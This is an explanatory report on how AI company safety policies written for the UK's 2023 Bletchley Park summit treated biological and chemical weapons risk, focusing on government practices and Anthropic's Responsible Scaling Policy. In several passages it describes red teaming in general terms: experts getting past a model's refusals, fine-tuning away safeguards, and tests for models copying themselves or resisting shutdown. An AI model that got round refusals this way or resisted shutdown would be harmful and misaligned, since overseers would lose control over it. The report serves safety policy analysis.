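# Biological and chemical risks in the AI company safety policies the UK requested before the Bletchley Park summit

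## What did the UK ask AI companies to publish, and when?

In September 2023 the UK government asked several leading AI developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. It wanted the policies made public before the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups that it was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Seven companies answered: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 27 October the government announced the first six answers and published alongside them its own *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists 42 practices that readers could compare with the answers.

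One of the government's concerns was that people could use AI to obtain biological or chemical weapons. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the meeting would focus on misuse of AI by people and loss of human control over advanced systems. Its first example of misuse was a "bad actor" using AI to help with biological or cyber-attacks. In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, the UK Government (2023) gave the spread of information "that could undermine biosecurity" as an example of the risks the summit would address.

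### The vocabulary of the exercise

The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In autumn 2023 this included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, neither of which would qualify now.

Chem-bio misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to help develop, acquire or use biological or chemical weapons. It does not include accidents. Several companies write instead about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Because this category is wider, a promise to test for CBRN risks covers chem-bio misuse but does not specify how much of the testing will concern it.

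Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with existing tools such as a search engine. Much knowledge relevant to weapons is already in libraries and online, so a model adds little if it only repeats that knowledge, but it may add more if it finds, sorts and explains it to a novice. For its answer to the UK, OpenAI (2023) compared GPT-4 with search engines by having testers put the same questions to both.

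Developers look for dangerous abilities mainly through model evaluation and red teaming. A model evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it often produces a number that developers can compare across models. In red teaming, people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find out what harm it could enable. For example, a biosecurity specialist might pose as someone who wants a weapon and see how much the model helps.

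Neither kind of test is much use unless someone has decided beforehand what a bad result would mean. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer must act. The UK uses the term "responsible capability scaling" for setting such thresholds and tying each one to safeguards or a pause in the work.

### From the request to the answers

According to the UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the companies published their policies after a request "last month" from the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan. This is the best evidence for the date of the request, and it indicates September but not the exact day. Donelan had opened formal talks about the summit with other countries and AI companies on 4 September, and the request may have been part of those talks. The statement to Parliament on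 19 September does not mention the request, but one of the five summit objectives in it was to settle the "appropriate measures" that individual organisations should take on frontier safety, and a request for company policies would fit that objective.

Anthropic noted in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* that it had also sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, so it had at most five weeks to write them and perhaps much less. OpenAI's answer is dated 26 October. On the same day, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. The government said in a press release the next day that the institute could continue the discussion of company policies. The summit opened on 1 November.

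No copy of the request appears to be public, but the government and two of the companies that received it have described it. On the page with the companies' answers, the UK Government wrote that it had asked "several leading AI companies" to outline their policies across nine areas. Anthropic arranged its reply under nine headings that it attributed to the government. Microsoft described the "UK Government's AI Safety Policies Request" as a request for information about nine areas of practice and investment. The three accounts agree on the headings. None shows whether the government asked specific questions under each heading or mentioned biological or chemical weapons.

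Because of this gap, if a company wrote nothing about biological weapons under some heading, readers can't tell whether it skipped a question about them or never received one.

Anthropic sent its letter three weeks before the government published its list of 42 practices, so the companies can't be assumed to have been responding to the published list. Officials described the list as a point of reference for companies and a "companion for readers of these policies". But they also wrote that they had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout its development, and some of the seven companies may well have seen parts of it in draft.

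### The nine areas

The government presented the areas in three groups. The first contained only responsible capability scaling. The second contained six areas that, according to the government, many leading companies had already committed to in voluntary pledges to the White House in July 2023. The third contained two further areas that the government suggested, one on misuse and one on training data. The White House pledges contain eight numbered commitments, and the table pairs them with the UK areas by their wording.

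| UK area | What it concerns | White House commitment of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Thresholds for risk, with safeguards or a pause tied to each | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Tests for dangerous capabilities and other harms | 1: internal and external red teaming |
| Model reporting and information sharing | What developers tell governments, one another and the public | 2 and 6: information sharing; public reports on models |
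| Security controls, including securing model weights | Protection against theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 3: cybersecurity and insider threats |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Ways for outsiders to report flaws | 4: third-party discovery of flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and similar marks | 5: marks on audio and visual content |
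| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Research on safety and on effects on society | 7: research on societal risks |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Detection and prevention of harmful use after release | None |
| Data input controls and audits | Removal of training data that could give a model dangerous capabilities | None |

The eighth American commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, has no counterpart on the UK list.

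The government's page of company answers gives a short description of each of the nine headings, but neither the headings nor the descriptions mention biology or chemistry. A company could therefore respond to every heading without mentioning weapons. The subject still fits under at least four of them. A developer can set a threshold for help with weapons, test for such help before release, monitor for users who seek it afterwards, and keep the most hazardous material out of the training data. Three of those four are the areas the UK added to the White House list, so a company that only reported progress on its July pledges would have had little to say in most of the places where chemical or biological misuse might come up.

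### The weapons clause in the White House commitments

The July pledges address such weapons only in the first commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the companies promised to red-team their models before major public releases, with help from independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to a list of dangers that begins with biological, chemical and radiological risks. This included considering how AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

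Three months later the UK government suggested in its own document that developers evaluate models for the capacity to help users in "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". The White House text lists the same four activities and three classes of weapon in the same order, and it also leaves out nuclear weapons, the fourth member of CBRN. British officials openly took six of their areas from the July pledges, so it seems very likely that they took this phrase as well. The White House text is therefore one source of the UK document's references to biological and chemical weapons, but probably not the only one, since the government had already given biological attacks as an example of what the summit was meant to address.

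The difference in wording affects what a company would have to show. The American wording implies uplift, because lowering a barrier means making something easier than it was before. The British wording requires only that a model can assist a user, which on a strict reading includes repeating a public fact. However, the British officials' example of a model that helps users "troubleshoot" their efforts to produce biological weapons suggests more serious help. The officials also said only that an evaluation "could include" weapons capabilities, whereas the American signatories had promised to attend to them.

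The July commitments and the UK request also covered different ranges of models. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the White House named as examples. They therefore did not cover the systems the public was already using. The UK's definition of frontier AI was slightly wider because it also included models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

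When Donelan's request arrived, the companies had already made a public promise about biological and chemical risk some two months earlier. They had also promised to publish reports on major new models with the results of their safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible. Several of them used the UK's request to report on those pledges. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), posted on 27 October, presented the summit as a continuation of the White House work, and the company's answer to the request listed the relevant July commitments at the head of each section. Inflection, a smaller company that made a personal AI assistant, likewise tied its use of outside experts in red teaming to the July commitments in *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023).

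### Six companies or seven

The government named six companies that were publishing their policies in the notes to its press release: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Independent's report on the announcement, *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push*, lists the same six. The government's page of answers adds Inflection as a seventh.

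Inflection was probably late. Its policy is dated 30 October, three days after the press release and two days before the summit. By the following night, So8res (2023) had counted seven companies in a forum post, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. The government's page is still dated 27 October, which is correct for the page and most of its contents, but the Inflection entry seems to have been added later.

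The seven companies on the UK list are nearly the same as those that signed voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in July. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK list differs only in naming Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead of Google. Eight more companies joined the American commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but none of them is on the UK list. The list also omits Mistral AI and xAI, two developers of general-purpose models whose leaders attended the summit's session on safety testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

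It is unclear whether any of these absent companies received the request. So8res wrote that the government had asked seven companies, but the government itself said only "several leading AI companies" and published the names of those that answered. A company that declined would not appear in that record, so it can't show whether every company that was asked replied.

### A request without a penalty

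The request was voluntary, and the government attached no penalty to a refusal or a thin answer. It called its own list of practices a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It said that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies and that the companies were best placed to judge which ones applied to them. Donelan called the publication "the start of the conversation".

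Any pressure the exercise put on companies came from publicity. The UK Government's *Policy Updates*, on the summit's website, grouped links to each company's policy under the same nine headings, so readers could compare seven answers on one subject. This gave companies a modest incentive, but it was weaker for subjects without their own heading, such as chemical and biological misuse.

In May 2024, 16 companies accepted firmer terms in the Seoul commitments. The UK Government announced that each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

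## What does the government's own document say about biological and chemical weapons?

*Emerging processes* discusses biological weapons briefly and chemical weapons hardly at all. In the 45 pages of the UK Government's PDF edition, "biological" occurs four times, in three places. "Chemical", "radiological" and "biosecurity" occur once each, and "nuclear" and "CBRN" do not occur. "Weapons" occurs six times, but three of those uses refer to weapons of any kind.

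A word count is only a crude measure of the document's relevance to these weapons, because much of the document is about "dangerous capabilities", which officials defined as the abilities of an AI system to cause significant harm through misuse or accident. Help with a biological or chemical weapon clearly fits that definition, so most of the general advice applies to it. The count is still a fair guide to how much a developer would find on these weapons specifically.

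### Where weapons come up

Four of the nine areas mention biology or weapons.

| Area | What officials suggest | What they name |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models for dangerous capabilities | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Weigh the harm of publishing how a model was made | "Biological capabilities" |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Filter users' requests and the model's replies | Weapons in general |
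| Data input controls and audits | Look for hazardous material in training data | Weapons in general; biological weapons |

The evaluation practice matters most because it is the only one that suggests testing for help with these weapons. The UK Government gave three examples of dangerous capabilities to test for: offensive cyber skills, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, described in nearly the same words as in the White House pledges. The document mentions chemical weapons nowhere else, and its other advice that would cover them applies to every dangerous capability.

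The reference to "biological capabilities" concerns copying the model, though it is easy to misread as a warning about leaked recipes. Officials were worried that if a developer publishes in detail how it produced a model, others will find it easier to produce a similar one. They wrote that this may be harmful if the model has dangerous capabilities, such as biological or surveillance capabilities, or could be modified to have them.

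The most practical of these passages is about training data. Officials suggested that developers check their data for information about weapons manufacturing or terrorism, and bring in biosecurity experts to spot material relevant to biological weapons that non-experts might miss. The advice is sensible, since a search for alarming words would return a lot of journalism and history and could miss a dull technical paper that matters more. Chemistry presumably presents the same problem, but officials did not suggest consulting chemists.

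The advice on filters is less specific. Its example is blocking inputs that request advice on building weapons and outputs that give instructions for building them. Officials did not say which weapons they meant, so a company that blocked only questions about firearms and explosives could claim to have followed the example.

### Where they don't

The day before the government published the document, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He listed this danger first, before terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and loss of control. The document gives these weapons less emphasis. This is partly reasonable, because the government had published a separate analysis of the risks with the speech, and the document was meant to list processes. But officials illustrated many of those processes with examples of harm, and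 in two important places they chose harms other than biological and chemical weapons.

In its practice on risk thresholds, the government's document gives the example of an objective to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The summary of the area containing that practice repeats both examples. The area on misuse opens by mentioning cyberattacks, disinformation and criminal activity, and the crimes it then lists are fraud, online child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse.

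The area on research has the same gap. None of the ten topics officials listed for safety research, which range from interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) to privacy, is about biological or chemical misuse. Officials also suggested that developers build tools to defend people against harms from their models, and gave detecting child abuse material and AI-generated content as the examples. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which biosecurity specialists often recommend, would be a natural biological example, but the document does not mention it. The UK Government's press release on the document does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

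The government's requests still apply to biological and chemical weapons. Officials asked for risk assessments that try to cover all plausible and consequential risks, "including low-probability risks of severe harm", which describes a biological attack better than fraud. They also asked developers to prepare for worst-case misuse.

A worked example of a threshold for biological risk would still have been more useful to the companies than one about fraud, because fraud is an easier case. Fraud is common, so a company can count attempts after release and tighten its safeguards in response. A biological attack would be rare and might be disastrous the first time, so a developer has to set its threshold from tests it runs beforehand.

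### The standard for a threshold

The document is much stronger on what a threshold should look like. In the UK Government's account, the developer starts with the outcome it wants to avoid and links it to capabilities a model might show. The developer then turns this into "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had met the threshold.

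Suppose a company promises not to release a model that poses a serious biological risk. This fails the standard, because two reviewers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was serious. A better threshold would name a test, a comparison and a score. It might say, for example, that the company will act if people without training in biology do better by a stated margin on a fixed set of harmless planning tasks when they use the model than when they use only a search engine. Anyone with the results could then check whether the model had crossed the line. (The example is only an illustration and does not come from the document.)

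Officials say that agreeing in advance how to handle a bad result lets a company respond as soon as it gets one, and lets outsiders hold the company to its decision.

Officials also recognised that the standard is hard to meet. The science of evaluation was young, they wrote, and no set of predefined observations was likely to detect every risk reliably. Testing is especially difficult for weapons because nobody can ask volunteers to make one to see whether the model helped. Testers have to use safer tasks instead, and a good score on those may overstate or understate how much the model would help with a real weapon. Officials expected a gap between the purpose of a threshold and what the tests measure, and asked developers to keep narrowing it.

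To address this, they proposed letting risk assessments draw on wider evidence, including surprises in exploratory testing, expert forecasts and information from other developers. They suggested paying particular attention to models combined with other models or tools. In biology, for example, a chatbot could help a novice operate specialised scientific software, and testing the two separately would not reveal this.

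This remedy conflicts with the standard, though, because people can agree on a score more easily than on how far to trust an expert's forecast. The more a company relies on judgement, the harder it is for an outsider to show that the company has ignored its own threshold. The testable observations are probably best read as a minimum. If the model meets them, the company must act, and other evidence may give it reason to act sooner. Officials did not say this, but it fits their suggestion that companies set conservative "buffer" thresholds, so that they act before a model reaches the level that really worries them.

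### What to publish and what to hold back

Openness was the main purpose of the exercise, but full openness about biological and chemical risks could be dangerous. The UK Government wrote that it may be good for developers to report summary results of tests for dangerous capabilities, while publishing detailed techniques for drawing those capabilities out of a model may be harmful. Those techniques could motivate other people to acquire the capabilities, or help them to do so.

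The document repeats this caution in several other areas. Someone could use parts of a content filter, or the data behind it, to train a more dangerous model. Methods for finding hazardous information in a dataset would also help someone who wants that information, so developers should share the methods carefully and securely store whatever they find. Publicly reporting a flaw in a model may not be justified if the developer can't fix it or would need a very long time to do so.

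Officials suggested that developers give complete information to the relevant authorities and a redacted version to everyone else. They warned against redacting too much, since very strict rules on disclosure would produce "excessive opacity", and suggested that an independent panel of experts oversee the decisions.

A company has a good reason not to describe the questions it asked a model about weapons, or the tricks that got past the model's refusals. But the government's list of things to share when a model is released includes the time and resources spent on evaluation, the evaluators' expertise, independence and access, the limitations of their tests, and the model's risks before and after safeguards. A company could publish nearly all of this about its biological testing without helping anyone make a weapon.

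A threshold is supposed to let several observers with the same information agree on whether it has been crossed, but most of the public will never have that information for weapons risks, and the document does not resolve this problem. The observers would have to be government officials or outside evaluators with special access. In October 2023 the UK had only just announced the institute that might do this work, and officials conceded that the "relevant government authorities" the document mentions might not exist yet.

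### One finding taken through the nine areas

Testers might find that a new model can help people without specialist training diagnose problems in their weapons work. This is close to the government's own example of a model that helps users "troubleshoot". Officials did not work through such a case in the document, but the practices they described together form a fairly complete response.

Before training a new model, a developer following all of the document's practices would assess the risk of the model giving help with biological or chemical weapons, set a threshold for that help, and decide which safeguards would apply above it, all as part of responsible capability scaling. It would also test earlier or similar models to see how the ability grows with size, and tell the government which dangerous capabilities it expected the new model to have.

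Under the evaluation area, the developer would test the model at several points during training, again before release, and regularly afterwards. It would also bring in independent evaluators, give them enough time, and let them test a version without safeguards. Access to that version is important for weapons because a finished model may refuse to answer but still contain the knowledge, which would be fully available to a user who gets past the refusal or a thief who removes it. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to see what a determined user could make it do. For tests that involve national security, officials suggested a secure environment and staff with security clearance.

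Once the result meets the threshold, the developer has to decide whether to continue. It would first inform the government and propose safeguards. It would then put them in place, assess the remaining risk, and inform the government again before release. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training, or reduce access if the model was already in use. A named person would be accountable for the decision. The developer would start with a small or reversible release, and be especially wary of publishing the model's weights, because it could never recall them and users could remove the safeguards.

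The government would then get the full results, including whether the developer had expected the capability. Other developers would get general lessons from the testing, and the public would get a summary without the methods.

Under security controls, the developer would protect the model's weights, perhaps before its own staff began to use the model. Officials noted that even possessing some models may be dangerous if the developer can't secure them. The developer would screen people with access and limit what each could reach. It would also protect test records, because officials counted information about unsafe capabilities among the assets a developer should guard.

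If the developer went ahead with a release, it would rely mostly on the practices against misuse:

- It would train the model to refuse, and filter both the requests and the replies.
- It would watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filters, and warn, restrict or ban them.
- It would check customers' identities, and might keep the riskier functions for verified users at established institutions.
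- It would have a procedure for telling the authorities about a user who seemed to be planning grave harm.
- It would be ready to return quickly to an earlier version of the model or to withdraw it entirely, would have rehearsed this, and would have settled in advance who could give the order.

These measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, and officials said many of them are unavailable once the developer has published the weights.

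Outsiders could use a vulnerability reporting channel to tell the developer about new ways around the refusals. The developer would report serious ones to the authorities, and might keep them from the public until it had a fix. Under the research practices, the developer would also improve its tests and try to have defensive tools ready by release, even if this meant a delay.

Under the data practices, the developer would audit the training data with help from biosecurity experts to see how far it explained the result, and might remove the relevant material before training another model. It would also check the data that customers use for fine-tuning. Officials acknowledged that removal might not be enough, since a model can sometimes infer information that was missing from its training data.

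Identifiers of AI-generated material would do very little to prevent the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. A watermark shows that a machine wrote a text, which wouldn't deter someone who wants a weapon. A searchable database of the model's outputs might help investigators after an attack, but officials proposed such databases for spotting AI-generated content, not for such investigations.

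The practices include many steps for a developer to take after a worrying finding, but they don't define how much help is too much. A company could adopt all 42 and still set its threshold so high that a model that gave real help to a novice would pass. Officials suggested two partial checks, which a developer could decline: consulting governments and other outsiders when setting thresholds, and possibly making the thresholds public.

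### The document's standing and its contributors

The UK Government called its list of practices a menu, not policy that anyone must enact. It warned that some of the practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable, and that the list left out valuable measures nobody had yet considered. It also put the practices in no order of importance. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons therefore has the same formal weight as research into watermarks, and a company that did only the watermark research would not have broken any rule.

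Officials also wrote that the list would need regular updates. As of January 2026, the UK Government's page for the document showed no updates since it was published on 27 October 2023.

The document's acknowledgements list nine organisations and four Oxford academics who helped, for example by commenting on drafts or suggesting practices, but don't show who suggested what. The organisations include RAND, an American research organisation with a long record in national security; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including biological ones; and the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit that had tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI are also listed. None of the nine works only on biology or chemistry, but at least two knew the subject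 well, so the document's thin treatment of it probably isn't due to a lack of people to ask.

Officials also shared the document before publication with the companies that were publishing policies, but did not say when. Anthropic answered three weeks before publication and may not have seen a draft by then, while OpenAI answered the day before and could well have read one. The government may also have drawn on the companies' practices, since officials said developers were already following some of those in the document. If a company's answer matches the government's list, either may have taken the practice from the other.

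## How did Anthropic tie biological weapons risk to a commitment to pause?

Anthropic's policy on thresholds, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023, before the UK asked for one and about two weeks before the company sent its letter to the government. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the first of Anthropic's nine answers, is mostly a summary of that policy. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with the safety measures their abilities required. Its standard example of deliberate misuse was terrorists or states using a model to create biological weapons.

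The promise to pause covered only catastrophes. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. A model that could at most help someone poison a dozen people would not have triggered a pause, though Anthropic's rules for users already forbade such help.

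### The safety levels

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms, and the policy applies the same principle to AI models. Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built, while the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. The company therefore defined only the levels up to ASL-3, and promised to define each later level before it trained models at the level below.

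ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model may give instructions for building a biological weapon, but they are too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine would find. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too.

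Anthropic was less frank on this point in its answer to the UK than in its policy. In the policy, it estimated that Claude 2 and similar models, without safeguards, sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that people could not easily find elsewhere. It judged the risk low because the information was inconsistent. In the answer, it wrote only that current models "appear to be ASL-2".

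A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, whether by giving more people dangerous abilities, lowering the cost of an attack or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic measured this uplift against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and expected the risk to rise first from non-state attackers such as terrorist groups. A model also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

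Anthropic left other companies' models out of this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". If they were included, every developer could argue that its dangerous model added little risk because a competitor's was already just as dangerous.

At this stage, Anthropic would assess the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, including any that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. It would disregard the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals for that amount.

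Anthropic told the UK that ASL-4 was too far from present systems to define. In version 1.0, however, it guessed that AI might by then be the main source of national security risk in a major area such as biological weapons, or that releasing a model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

### Conditions for training and release

Anthropic set one group of conditions for possessing an ASL-3 model and another for letting anyone use it. Before training an ASL-3 model, the company had to secure the weights so that criminals and terrorist groups were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also had to limit knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it, and define ASL-4 and tests for it. These conditions applied even if Anthropic never meant to release the model.

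Before release, Anthropic had to add safeguards and show that they worked. World-class specialists, working with people skilled at prompting, had to try and fail to get help with catastrophic misuse from the protected model. They would cover at least CBRN and cyber risks, and Anthropic expected them to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic. When it announced the policy, Anthropic contrasted this requirement with a mere commitment to perform red teaming, which a company can keep whatever the result.

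The other conditions for release included automatic detection of misuse, records of inputs and outputs kept for at least 30 days, and cooperation with the police or security services in the most serious cases. If someone found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic would close it promptly, for example within half the time an attacker would realistically need to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic might give a small group of vetted researchers access to hazardous biology that they needed for work on cancer. The red teaming had to cover every form of release, and Anthropic conceded that an ASL-3 model might never pass if the company published the weights.

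At Bletchley Park, Anthropic's chief executive set a slightly stricter standard than the company's written policy. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, said that the released version of an ASL-3 model must "never" produce information that raises CBRN risks in practice, even when world experts and AI engineers attack it together. He expected this to take research breakthroughs. The written policy allows occasional dangerous answers if testers can't get them in enough detail, or often enough, to significantly enable a catastrophe.

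### When training had to stop

For this to work, Anthropic had to notice a dangerous ability before it fully developed, so it promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved.

It also aimed to have the tests give warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just short of the warning level at one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next. It would then trigger the warning but still be short of the sixfold increase that would make it dangerous. The remaining margin lets training continue while staff run the tests.

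Once a test gave a warning, the next step depended on what Anthropic found:

- If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
- If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious.
- If the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
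- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This matters because a young company that needs its next model to pay its bills can't credibly promise to stop building it. During a pause, existing customers would keep the models they had.

The procedure's weakness is that Anthropic would judge its own tests. Its staff would decide whether a warning was a false alarm, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. The policy gave outsiders no veto over either decision. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

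### The missing test for biological weapons

Version 1.0 states precisely what happens after a warning, but it doesn't define what counts as a warning for biological weapons. For autonomy, by contrast, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human specialist about two to eight hours. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggers the warning. Anthropic called these tasks placeholders, but they were specific enough to run immediately. For biological weapons, it published only a plan to develop tasks and a pass mark.

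Under this plan, Anthropic would first work with biosecurity experts to identify the most worrying attacks, considering who might attempt them, by what method, how likely they were and how much harm they would do. It would then decide which model abilities would raise the risk of those attacks too far above the present level. Finally, it would look for measurable signs that a model had those abilities, or would gain them as it grew. Anthropic intended to start with biology, then do the same for the other CBRN risks and for cyber-attacks.

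Anthropic's autonomy threshold comes close to the "specific, testable observations" that the government asked for five weeks later, but its biological threshold does not. Secrecy explains part of the difference, though Anthropic said it would share what it safely could with parties such as other developers. Anthropic also admitted that experts disagreed about nearly everything involved, including which threats were realistic and how large an increase in risk was meaningful. It therefore probably had no settled pass mark in September 2023.

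### The biosecurity red teaming of 2023

Anthropic's concern about biology came from a project it had finished that summer. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with "top biosecurity experts" who probed its model for harmful biological information, including how to design and acquire weapons. The company did not name the experts or their organisations.

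The experts and Anthropic's staff first agreed on what they were looking for. They considered how accurate a model had to be, and how often, before its help became dangerous, because an attacker usually has to combine many accurate pieces of information to cause harm. The experts then learned to converse with the model and get past its refusals, using a secure version without the monitoring that covered public users. Anthropic also turned some of this work into quantitative tests that it could repeat on later models.

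The experts found that the model could sometimes produce sophisticated, accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. It did so infrequently in most of the areas they studied, but more often in others. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic thought access to tools could make them more capable still. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, and enable tasks the attacker couldn't otherwise do. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fast, and might lead to real harm within two to three years.

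The evidence for uplift was weaker than this suggests. Anthropic said it still wanted to run an experiment comparing models with a search engine, so its claim about speeding up an attacker seems to have rested on expert judgement rather than measurement. It also withheld its test scores, so readers could not check what it meant by "frequently". The project is still good evidence that specialists who tried hard could get expert-level material out of a 2023 model.

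Anthropic reported some success with countermeasures. Changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and filters made it harder to collect the many linked answers an attacker would need. Anthropic had already added both to its public model.

Two months later, Anthropic wrote in the policy that this work had shown a model similar to Claude 2 to be "strictly below ASL-3". The experts had finished before the company published its definition of ASL-3, so Anthropic made this judgement afterwards rather than by testing the model against a threshold set in advance.

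### The other answers, and chemical weapons

The rest of Anthropic's reply contains little about biology. *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the answer where the subject fits most naturally, does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote there that it had contracted a third party to evaluate its model for misuse "potentially relevant to national security", but did not name the party, specify the kind of misuse or report the result. It gave more detail about tests by the Alignment Research Center, which looked for signs that a model could copy itself and resist being shut down.

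Anthropic discussed its biological work in a different answer, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, though without using the word "biology". It called the work in the July post a core area of its research and said that a former UK government official was leading it and starting a new team for it.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* covers enforcement in general, with nothing specific to weapons. A dedicated team tracked customers who broke the rules, automatic systems flagged violations, and people reviewed difficult cases and audited the filters. Anthropic promises to share information with governments and other developers about serious violations "on other platforms", an odd phrase that leaves unclear what the company would do about a would-be attacker on its own platform. The policy covers that case, but only for ASL-3 models.

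Anthropic also listed an answer on data controls, but its policy contains little on the subject. At ASL-2 and ASL-3, the policy does not require Anthropic to remove hazardous biology from training data, a step the government later suggested. Anthropic did say that it should filter the data customers use for automated fine-tuning.

Anthropic did not address chemical weapons separately. In version 1.0, the word "chemical" appears only where Anthropic spells out CBRN. The summary it sent to the UK mentions bioweapons twice but never mentions chemical weapons, and the 2023 red teaming covered only biology. Anthropic promised that red teaming at ASL-3 would cover extreme CBRN risks, so chemical weapons were within the policy's scope. But the policy's definition of catastrophe fits them less well, because a chemical attack could be dreadful and still kill far fewer than thousands of people.

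### The first use of ASL-3 safeguards

A year after the summit, Anthropic made the threshold clearer by specifying whom a model would have to help and with what. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and use them, though it did not define "significantly". The new version also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

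Other changes gave Anthropic more flexibility. The normal interval between full rounds of testing grew from three months to six. If ASL-3 safeguards were required but not ready, the company could use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

On its web page of policy changes, Anthropic also admitted several lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one unnamed area, the tests were not explicitly designed to provide the sixfold safety margin, which Anthropic said its methods could not yet predict with confidence. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was probably harmless, but the missing margin is more serious because the argument that Anthropic would stop in time depended on that margin.

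By early 2025, Anthropic was comparing people's performance on weapons-related tasks with and without its model, a comparison it had lacked in 2023. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small controlled studies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it. Even the best plan from someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice, and expert red teamers were divided. Anthropic decided that this model did not need ASL-3 safeguards but that one of its successors might.

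That successor was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's May 2025 report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, presents it as the first model the company released with ASL-3 safeguards. In a shorter account, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN threshold and was acting as a precaution. Its own rules may have required this, since they called for these safeguards on any model the company could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The safeguards were ready, so no pause was necessary.

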